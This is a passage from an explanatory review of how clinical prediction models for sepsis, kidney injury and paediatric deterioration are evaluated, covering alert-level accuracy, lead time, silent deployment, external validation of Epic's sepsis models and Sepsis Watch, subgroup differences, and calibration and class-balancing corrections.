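If the prediction window is 24 hours, the 10:00 alert counts as correct, with a lead time of 22 hours, even though the patient triggered it just by getting out of bed.

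Real systems show similar differences. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a set of gradient-boosted tree models for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. PPV was 12% per admission but 4% per alert, so staff would have had to respond to about 25 alerts for each correct one. Counting by admission hides repeated false alerts, because a child with ten of them counts only once.

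Sensitivity also depended on which events were counted. The models detected 73% of 99 events, which included cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, between 1 and 24 hours ahead. They detected only 36 of the 62 events (58%) that were the first in an admission, so they must have detected about 36 of the 37 later ones. Staff already know that a child who has had a cardiac arrest is at high risk, so the 58% is a better guide to how often the models would detect a risk that staff didn't already know about.

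AUROC also depends on how the scores are counted. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested one convolutional network for sepsis on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. AUROC was 0.67 with every hourly score, but 0.61 with a single score from six hours before sepsis began.

A third method, taking each patient's highest score, gave about the same result as using every score. But patients who stay longer have more chances to reach a high score by luck. When Do and colleagues shortened the records of patients without sepsis to lengths similar to those of patients with sepsis, the AUROC from this method rose by 0.08.

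They favour testing with every score up to discharge, because that is how a hospital would run the model. A test at exactly six hours before onset requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which clinicians don't know in advance. They also calculated that, at a sensitivity of 80%, the network would have produced 0.55 alerts an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or 11 an hour for 20 such patients. These figures don't include a refractory period to silence repeat alerts.

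### How much warning do staff get?

A long lead time can come from frequent alerts rather than early detection. In Philadelphia, the median time from the earliest counted alert to the event was 15 hours. The software could alert every 12 hours, and for some children it did so almost continuously during the three days before their first event. If a model alerted every 12 hours regardless of a child's condition, the earliest alert in the 24 hours before an event would come 12 to 24 hours before it, with a median of about 18. A median of 15 hours is therefore weak evidence that the models detected a change 15 hours early. Tweedy and colleagues themselves say lead time should be read alongside alert frequency and PPV.

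At long horizons, a model can also score well by recognising patients who are generally frail or very ill. To check for this, Do and colleagues tested horizons of up to 100 hours, because a model that specifically detects approaching sepsis should do little better than chance that far ahead. Performance fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed higher on the Boston data used to develop the network. This suggests that the network had partly learned signs of general illness or habits specific to the Boston hospital.

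Lead time also depends on when researchers say the event began. Many sepsis models use the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. An alert five hours before that point would have come two hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

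### The Korean simulation of kidney injury alerts

*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, published in May 2026, tested whether models that predict well at a single moment also predict well when they run repeatedly. The study used 157,323 admissions from two Korean hospitals and a Boston intensive care database. It compared three deep networks (recurrent, convolutional and transformer) with gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression. Some of the authors work for AITRICS, a Korean company that sells hospital prediction software.

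The researchers trained versions of each model to predict acute kidney injury (AKI) 0, 48 and 72 hours ahead. The 0-hour version uses data up to the diagnosis, so it is closer to detecting AKI than predicting it. They then simulated continuous use by scoring patients every 12 hours, from 72 hours before AKI until its onset. Patients who never developed AKI were scored at comparable times.

The 0-hour transformer improved steadily as AKI approached. At the hospital where the team developed the models, its AUROC rose from 0.806 at 72 hours before onset to 0.958 at onset. Models trained for longer horizons were less stable. At the second Korean hospital, the AUROC of one recurrent network trained for a 48-hour horizon fluctuated between 0.498, which is no better than chance, and 0.851.

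In the study, the 0-hour convolutional network had the best single-point AUROC at the development hospital, 0.961, compared with 0.924 for the transformer. But at an alert threshold of 0.5, its NNE ranged from 17.6 to 564 across the three sites, compared with 1.5 to 2.4 for the transformer. It flagged more than 98.6% of patients who did not develop AKI, while the transformer flagged 7.1 to 7.6%.

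This comparison is less fair than it looks, because 0.5 can be a strict threshold for one network and a lenient one for another. In the single-point test, the researchers gave each network its own threshold, and the order was reversed. The convolutional network had a PPV of 61.0% (NNE 1.6) and the transformer had a PPV of 39.6% (NNE 2.5).

An NNE of 564 is also hard to explain by a poor threshold alone. AKI occurred in 11.4% of admissions at the development hospital and 4.9% in Boston, so alerting for every admission would give NNEs of about 9 and 21. The network could only do worse by flagging patients without AKI at a higher rate than patients with it, unless the simulation counted something other than admissions. The result is a good reason to test alerts under continuous use, but it is weak evidence that transformers produce fewer false alerts.

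Another concern is that, to be included, patients with AKI had to have stayed at least 96 hours, but those without it only 24. The median stay in Boston was 1.6 days, so the time a patient had already spent in hospital might have been a strong predictor of AKI if a network could infer it. The deep networks also had their very large lead over the simpler models in Boston. At the second Korean hospital, the 0-hour convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.818 and the gradient-boosted trees 0.824.

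The transformer's median lead times, 73 to 93 hours at a higher threshold, should be read with similar caution. The study estimates that significant kidney damage begins about 48 hours before diagnosis. An alert three or four days before diagnosis would usually come before that damage, so it may reflect a patient's general risk more than an injury already under way.

### When a model detects the doctor's suspicion

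A sepsis model can appear accurate because its inputs reflect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. An order for lactate, blood cultures or antibiotics can raise the patient's risk score, and the alert then counts as correct although the doctor learns nothing new.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. Michigan researchers had already tested it once on their own patients. The model updated its score every 20 minutes, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6 out of 100.

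The team took each patient's highest score over three periods. The longest ended at discharge, the next when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the shortest at the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate. The team counted these orders as signs that clinicians were acting on possible sepsis. In 84.8% of stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

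| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and only one in five patients with sepsis had reached the alert threshold.

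The decline may also occur because the record contains less information earlier in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the last two steps, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information therefore probably explains much of the Epic model's drop, and reliance on clinicians' actions probably explains some of the rest.

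Using each patient's highest score may also have made the Epic model look worse, for the reason Do and colleagues describe. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, so patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high score. This could lower AUROC but not sensitivity, which depends only on patients with sepsis. The fall in sensitivity from 79% to 20% is therefore firmer evidence than AUROC that most of the model's correct alerts came too late to inform anyone.

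Doctors also sometimes order tests without suspecting sepsis. A doctor may measure lactate as a routine precaution and miss the sepsis, in which case a later alert could help. Excluding every score after the first order may therefore underestimate a model's value, while including them all overestimates it, so reporting both results gives a hospital a range.

Removing orders from a model's inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the definition of sepsis can also depend on orders, as it did for COMPOSER. The Berlin study had no laboratory culture data, so it identified suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotic treatment.

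### Running a model silently

In a silent deployment, a hospital runs the model on live records but hides its scores and alerts from staff, so the alerts can't change patients' care. Researchers can then compare the alerts with what happens to patients. This tests the model on data as they arrive, with delays and gaps, whereas a database of past records may include results that arrived late or were later corrected.

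In the Philadelphia test, which ran from January 7 to April 7, 2026, software collected data on 1,005 patients from the live record every 30 minutes and stored the predictions on a research server. Tweedy and colleagues had fixed the alert threshold in advance, using records from 2021 and 2022, so they could not adjust it to suit the new results.

| | Past records, 2021–2022 | Live and silent, 2026 |
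|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 80% | 73% |
| PPV per admission | 11% | 12% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The live results were close to those from past records, which is reassuring for a model trained on data from 2014 to 2020. However, they come only from the hospital that developed the model.

The test also compared the models with the unit's existing methods. An automated, rule-based warning tool detected 39% of the events, and staff detected 23% at their twice-daily meetings to identify high-risk children. But PPV per alert was 10% for the meetings and 4% for the models, so the models' extra detections came with many more false alerts. The comparison with staff is only rough, because they were looking for a broader range of problems than the events in the study.

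Silent running exposed technical problems that past records would not have shown. Some requests for data failed, and the software had to use older values. The median round of predictions took eight minutes, but 18 rounds took longer than the 30 minutes available. A version that used 12 variables instead of 550 detected 69% of events, not significantly fewer than the full version. The smaller version might be easier to maintain in a hospital with limited computing resources.

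A silent test can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether responding would help. It can also underestimate a model. If a nurse notices a child getting worse and prevents a cardiac arrest, a hidden alert an hour earlier counts as false, even though the danger was real.

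## Does a model still work in another hospital?

The Philadelphia models kept their accuracy on live data, but only at the hospital that built them. Most hospitals use a model built elsewhere, so they depend on external validation, a test of the model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. The results often differ from the developer's own and between hospitals.

### Why performance changes between hospitals

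One reason is that hospitals treat different patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In about 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained wrist below one with sepsis, and each such pair raises AUROC. Many inpatients without sepsis also have a fast pulse or failing kidneys, so they are harder to rank below patients with sepsis. A hospital that includes emergency visits in its test will therefore tend to report a higher AUROC than one that tests the same model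 only on admissions.

Event rates also differ between hospitals, and PPV falls where the event is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Hospitals differ in how quickly staff draw blood and how quickly the laboratory processes it, so the data available to a model early in a visit also differ. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the second version of its sepsis model in the first hour of a visit until a complete blood count is available. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version at four US health systems and had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30% at the University of Michigan.

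Hospitals also record the same measurement under different names, codes and units. A lactate of 2 mmol/L is the same as 18 mg/dL, so if a model trained on mmol/L were given the value 18, it would treat a nearly normal result as dangerously high. For *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021), Moor, Bennet and colleagues combined five databases from Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States. They had to match the variables, convert the units and compare the distributions of measurements to catch mistakes. One database contained only 35 of the 59 vital signs and laboratory tests they wanted.

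Finally, hospitals and researchers define the outcome differently. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is used for US hospital quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public health definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
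|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, with the same patients and model. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gave the highest PPV.

Researchers can apply the same definition of sepsis differently depending on the data available. For Sepsis-3, they usually identify a suspected infection from antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. Where Moor and colleagues had no culture data, they used repeated antibiotic doses instead. They compared the two methods in a Boston database that allowed both. Of all the suspected infections identified by either method, 69% were identified by both.

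### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The best-known model to fail in a new hospital is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. It is a penalised logistic regression, which is simpler than a deep learning model and has its weights kept small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although few outsiders had tested it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

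Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUROC of 0.63. Dai and Pratte (2021), who summarised the study for clinicians, give the number of stays with sepsis as 2,552, or 7%. The model reached the hospital's alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis. The rest of the two-by-two table follows by subtraction:

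| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 (alert) | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score stayed below 6 (no alert) | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so its PPV was 12%, and staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Picking the same share of patients (18%) at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases with a PPV of 7%, so the model did less than twice as well as chance.

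Many of its correct alerts were also for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. These patients were the most likely to benefit from an alert, and there was about one of them for every 38 alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that a higher one "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses" because it would reduce false positives. Epic is right that a higher threshold would produce fewer alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases at the lower threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The AUROC would have been the same.

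The more important dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called imprecise. A code assigned at discharge can show that a patient had sepsis but not when it started, and a case that doctors never recognised may have no code.

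Other evidence suggests that this difference could account for much of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes at another health system and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. In the later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, the model also ranked patients far better when the team included scores from after sepsis began. Both sides may therefore have calculated correctly. The Michigan figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning, because a score produced after sepsis has begun cannot predict it.

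A follow-up study examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. High rates of sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to establish which matters most.

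### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can retrain on its own records. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, so it isn't deep learning either. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits across four health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients before using it. To compare the systems, the team set each one's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

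| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The second version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

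Results still differed considerably between sites. Cleveland had a higher AUROC than Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was much rarer in Cleveland. Thresholds also differed widely, and Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. As with the first version, results were weaker at the two systems whose data came only from large referral hospitals, where a larger share of sepsis cases began after patients had left the emergency department.

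The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the criteria before the model could score them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model would have flagged about 42% of all cases. Missing them may matter less than it seems, since doctors might recognise many of them on arrival without a model.

At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, the median lead time was 3.4 hours, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly when they used only scores from before treatment. This was true when they removed scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores after the first lactate order. The model may therefore still rely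 partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

These results don't show how much the local training helped, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't comment on the model without that training. The closest comparison comes from three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, which ran the standard version silently with no local training. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, well within the range of the locally trained versions. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%.

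When Tuttle and colleagues instead scored the model hour by hour on whether it predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, AUROC fell to 0.62. Mass General Brigham's figure for the same horizon was 0.84. Local training might explain part of that gap, but the calculations also differ. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so ranking newly arrived patients above those on their third day did not raise the score. That ranking is easy because sepsis is much more common soon after arrival.

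### Deep models in new hospitals

Moor and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of a deep learning model across countries. Their transformer-style network estimated every hour whether an intensive care patient would develop sepsis within six hours. They excluded antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure from the inputs, so that the network couldn't base its predictions on treatment a doctor had already started.

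One study trained a separate network on each of four databases and tested it on other patients from the same database. For the external test, the study ran the three networks from the other databases on each patient and used the highest of the three scores. It set the threshold for a sensitivity of 80% and adjusted the results to a sepsis rate of 17% in every database.

| | Same database | Other databases |
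|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| PPV | 39% | 29% |
| Median lead time | 3.7 hours | 1.8 hours |

In a new database, the networks gave about 2.4 false alerts for every true one, up from 1.5, and half as much warning time. The event rate can't explain this, because it was the same in both sets of results. Moor and colleagues had already matched the variables and units, so the remaining explanations are mainly differences in patients, testing habits and how each database recorded infection. A hospital that connected such a network to its records without first matching variables and units could see a larger drop in performance.

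Moor and colleagues later fine-tuned their networks, meaning they continued training them on a small sample from the new site. According to the researchers who tested Sepsis Watch, this improved the results, but networks still did better on patients from the database they were originally trained on.

Another option is to train on data from several hospitals from the start. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues tested deep networks that predict death, acute kidney injury (AKI) and sepsis on 334,812 intensive care stays from four European and US sources. AUROC fell by as much as 0.2 at new hospitals. It fell less for networks trained on several sources, which did about as well as the best network trained on a single source. Similarly, Moor and colleagues found that combining the networks' scores matched or beat the best single network for each database. This is useful because a hospital can't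 know in advance which other hospital's model will suit it best.

Sepsis Watch performed much better. Duke University developed this recurrent network using records from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They describe no retraining on Summa's patients. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 at Summa, compared with 0.83 to 0.943 in different tests at Duke.

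The easier mix of patients probably explains some of this success. At Summa, 3.4% of emergency visits involved sepsis within 36 hours, and many patients went home after a few hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that more than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department developed sepsis. Duke's figure covers only admitted patients, so the true difference is smaller, but Summa's test clearly included many more low-risk patients.

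The table below compares two of Summa's departments at the same threshold of 0.6.

| | Akron City | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.960 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 91% |
| PPV | 20% | 13% |
| Alerts per day | 29 | 3 |
| Average lead time | 4.2 hours | 5.3 hours |

Green, which has no hospital attached, had the highest AUROC and sensitivity of the four but the lowest PPV, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

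Valan and colleagues also applied Duke's definition of sepsis at Summa, which removed a common cause of failure. That definition requires an order for a blood culture, so some of the model's accuracy may reflect doctors' suspicion of infection, and the study didn't test how well the model worked before such orders. Most of the authors work at Duke. Their results are good evidence that a deep network can work at another hospital without retraining, but they don't show that this one would do as well on Summa's inpatient wards or under another definition.

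### Differences between groups of patients

A model can perform well on average in a new hospital but do worse for some patients. The clearest concern is with DeepMind's model for acute kidney injury (AKI), whose training data included very few women. In *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, Cao and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model's key parts, trained their version on US veterans, and tested it both on veterans and at a large academic hospital.

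The rebuilt model did worse for women in both places. Its risk estimates for milder AKI were less accurate for women than for men, and it was worse at ranking women by their risk of more severe AKI. Cao and colleagues then updated the model with records from the academic hospital, which had similar numbers of men and women. This largely removed the difference between the sexes at that hospital, but not among veterans. If too few women in the training data were the whole problem, the update should have helped female veterans too. They may differ from other women in age, illnesses or how their care is recorded. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model retrained on balanced data elsewhere will work equally well for its own male and female patients.

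The sepsis models show no comparable gap between the sexes. At Tufts, AUROC was 0.86 for both men and women, although sensitivity at the shared threshold was 65% for men and 59% for women. Age made a much larger difference:

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% |

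Among patients over 69, nearly a third of those without sepsis triggered an alert. Among those under 34, the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases, although there were only 54. A hospital with many elderly patients should therefore expect a higher rate of false alerts than the Tufts average.

Results by race were more even. The Epic model's AUROC at Tufts was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, and Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern. At Akron City, Sepsis Watch had an AUROC of 0.911 for Black patients and 0.918 for White patients. Valan and colleagues attribute this similarity partly to Duke's training data, in which 30% of patients were Black, but they didn't compare Sepsis Watch with a network trained on less diverse data.

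All of these comparisons use definitions of sepsis that require a doctor to have ordered a culture, antibiotics or both, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised count as not having it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model can learn to give that group lower scores, and those scores would count as correct in a test against the same records.

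## Do the predicted probabilities mean what they say?

Machine learning studies across medicine omit calibration (the match between predicted and observed risks) more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery. Many omit it even when they claim external validation.

Researchers usually measure and correct calibration on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

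| Risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −2.94 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 |

Adding the same number to every patient's log-odds raises or lowers all the predicted risks, keeps the patients in the same order, and keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

### Four levels of calibration

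Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels, each stricter than the one before.

At the first level of calibration, the average prediction matches the event rate. Suppose a model's predictions for 1,000 ward patients add up to 80 expected deteriorations, but only 50 happen. The ratio of observed to expected events is 0.63, so the model overestimates risk. The calibration intercept measures the same error as the amount to add to every patient's log-odds to make the average prediction correct. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative one means the predictions are too high.

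A correct average can hide errors that cancel out, such as high risks that are too high and low risks that are too low. The second level therefore also requires the right spread. Researchers fit a straight line to the results:

observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Here b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

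The third level requires the observed event rate to match the predicted risk at every value, at 2% as well as at 60%. A calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee this, because they come from a straight-line fit, and the relationship between predicted and observed risk may be curved.

The fourth level requires correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian. Researchers instead check the groups that matter to them, such as men and women or different wards, because good overall calibration can hide errors within a group. In a recent intensive care study, *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, the score's overall results were almost perfect, with a slope of 1.011 and an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.005. But among patients who stayed two days or less, 40% more died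 than the score predicted. Part of that gap may come from the choice of group, because death ends a stay and early deaths therefore collect in the short-stay group. Staff also can't know the length of a stay in advance, so groups they can identify at the time of prediction give a fairer test.

### Calibration plots and summary measures

Researchers use a calibration plot to test the third level. They sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups (often ten of equal size), and plot the share of each group that had the event against the group's average predicted risk. A point lies on the diagonal when the two match and below it when the model overestimated risk. Some researchers draw a smooth curve instead of using groups.

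Rare events make these plots hard to read. If 1% of patients have the event, nine of the ten groups may lie close to zero, while the top group mixes patients at 3% risk with patients at 50%. An alert threshold would often fall inside that top group, where the plot has only one point. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum for these plots of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. That takes about 4,000 patients at an event rate of 5%, and 20,000 at 1%. The silent test in Philadelphia had only 62 patients with an event.

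The result of that test also depends on which predictions it included. Tweedy and colleagues assessed calibration on one prediction per admission, taken about two hours before the first event in admissions that had one. About 5% of these admissions had an event, but in live use the model would score patients every half hour, and a far smaller share of those scores would precede an event. Even perfect calibration in this test would therefore not have meant that patients with a live score of 30% had a 30% risk.

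The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% adds 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A model that gives everyone the event rate e has a Brier score of e × (1 − e), which is 0.25 at an event rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. A score of 0.01 can therefore look excellent for a rare event although the model can't tell one patient from another. The scaled Brier score corrects for this:

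scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (e × (1 − e))

The score is 0 for a model that predicts the overall event rate for every patient, 1 for perfect predictions, and negative for a model that does worse than predicting the event rate. The Philadelphia models scored 0.14.

Both versions of the Brier score combine ranking with calibration, so a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration. The organ failure study compared a revised organ failure score with the original. The revised one had a better Brier score (0.112 against 0.123, where lower is better), but its predictions were on average further from the observed frequencies, so the improvement must have come from better ranking.

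The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. Researchers group patients by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (patients in group / all patients) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

When events are rare, the ECE can be small even if the model is badly wrong about the few patients who would trigger an alert, because it averages over many low-risk patients. Suppose a model gives 100 of 10,000 patients a 60% risk when their true risk is 20%, and is correct for everyone else. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.004, which looks negligible, yet the model predicts three times the true risk for every patient near the top of the list. The ECE also depends on how researchers group the patients. In their 2024 guidance on performance measures, Van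 Calster and colleagues recommend the calibration plot over any single number, because a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

### Why neural networks are often miscalibrated

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their predictions are too close to 0 and 1. This is partly because training reduces a penalty that keeps shrinking as correct predictions become more extreme. Raising a correct prediction from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.11 to 0.01. Training can therefore keep pushing predictions toward 0 and 1 even after the network has ranked all its training patients correctly. New patients are less predictable than those it was trained on, so its extreme predictions for them are often wrong.

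*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the problem of poor calibration widely known. It found that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer classification errors, and that network size and training method strongly affected calibration. Later research found that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were better calibrated than convolutional networks. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), this may not carry over to clinical models that use tables of measurements, because their calibration depends more on the amount and type of training data than on the architecture.

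The evidence from intensive care is mixed. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) reports that a network predicting death from clinical notes was clearly overconfident at high risks. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* describes the opposite fault in other networks run on outside data. It calls this "probability compression", in which predictions cluster too closely together. Overconfidence is not unique to neural networks. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared two tree models on five public datasets, most of them non-medical, and found an average ECE of 0.082 for gradient boosting and 0.023 for a random forest, which averages many separate trees.

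The second common cause is that many developers deliberately balance the training data until half the examples have the event. They do this because, if only 5% of patients have the event, a model can be right 95% of the time by predicting that nobody will. They may discard patients without the event (undersampling), repeat patients with it (oversampling), or create artificial patients with it by blending the measurements of similar real ones (SMOTE). The event is then far more common in the training data than on the ward, so the model overestimates everyone's risk.

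*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing changed AUROC by 0.01 or less in the typical comparison, but Brier scores got worse. The clearest example for deep learning is a neural network that identified people with diabetes in a US telephone survey, where 13.9% of respondents had the disease. Predicting a 13.9% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.120.

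| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.098 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.183 | −1.83 | 0.98 |
| Oversampled | 0.82 | 0.173 | −1.71 | 0.90 |
| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 | −1.47 | 0.62 |

All three balanced networks ranked people almost as well as the original, but their probabilities were worse than a constant guess. The same thing happened to a gradient-boosted model that predicted death within 48 hours in a German intensive care unit. Undersampling lowered its AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88 but raised its Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155, when a constant guess would have scored 0.044. Balancing did improve ranking in one dataset, where undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 0.88 to 0.91, although its Brier score rose sevenfold.

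Developers who balance their data usually want higher sensitivity, which they can get more simply by lowering the threshold. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) showed this with logistic regression models for ovarian cancer. Models trained on the original data found about 30% of cancers at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of women with cancer in the training data, raised sensitivity to roughly 70%, about the same as models trained on balanced data reached at a threshold of 50%.

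### Correcting for balanced training data

A developer who has balanced the data can often undo the damage with arithmetic. A model's predicted odds are the product of two things, namely the odds of the event in the training data and the strength of the evidence from the patient's measurements. The evidence is how much more common those measurements are among patients with the event than among patients without it. Balancing changes the first part but should leave the second alone. The correction therefore replaces the training odds with the real ones, which on the log-odds scale means one subtraction and one addition:

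corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds − log-odds of the training rate + log-odds of the real rate

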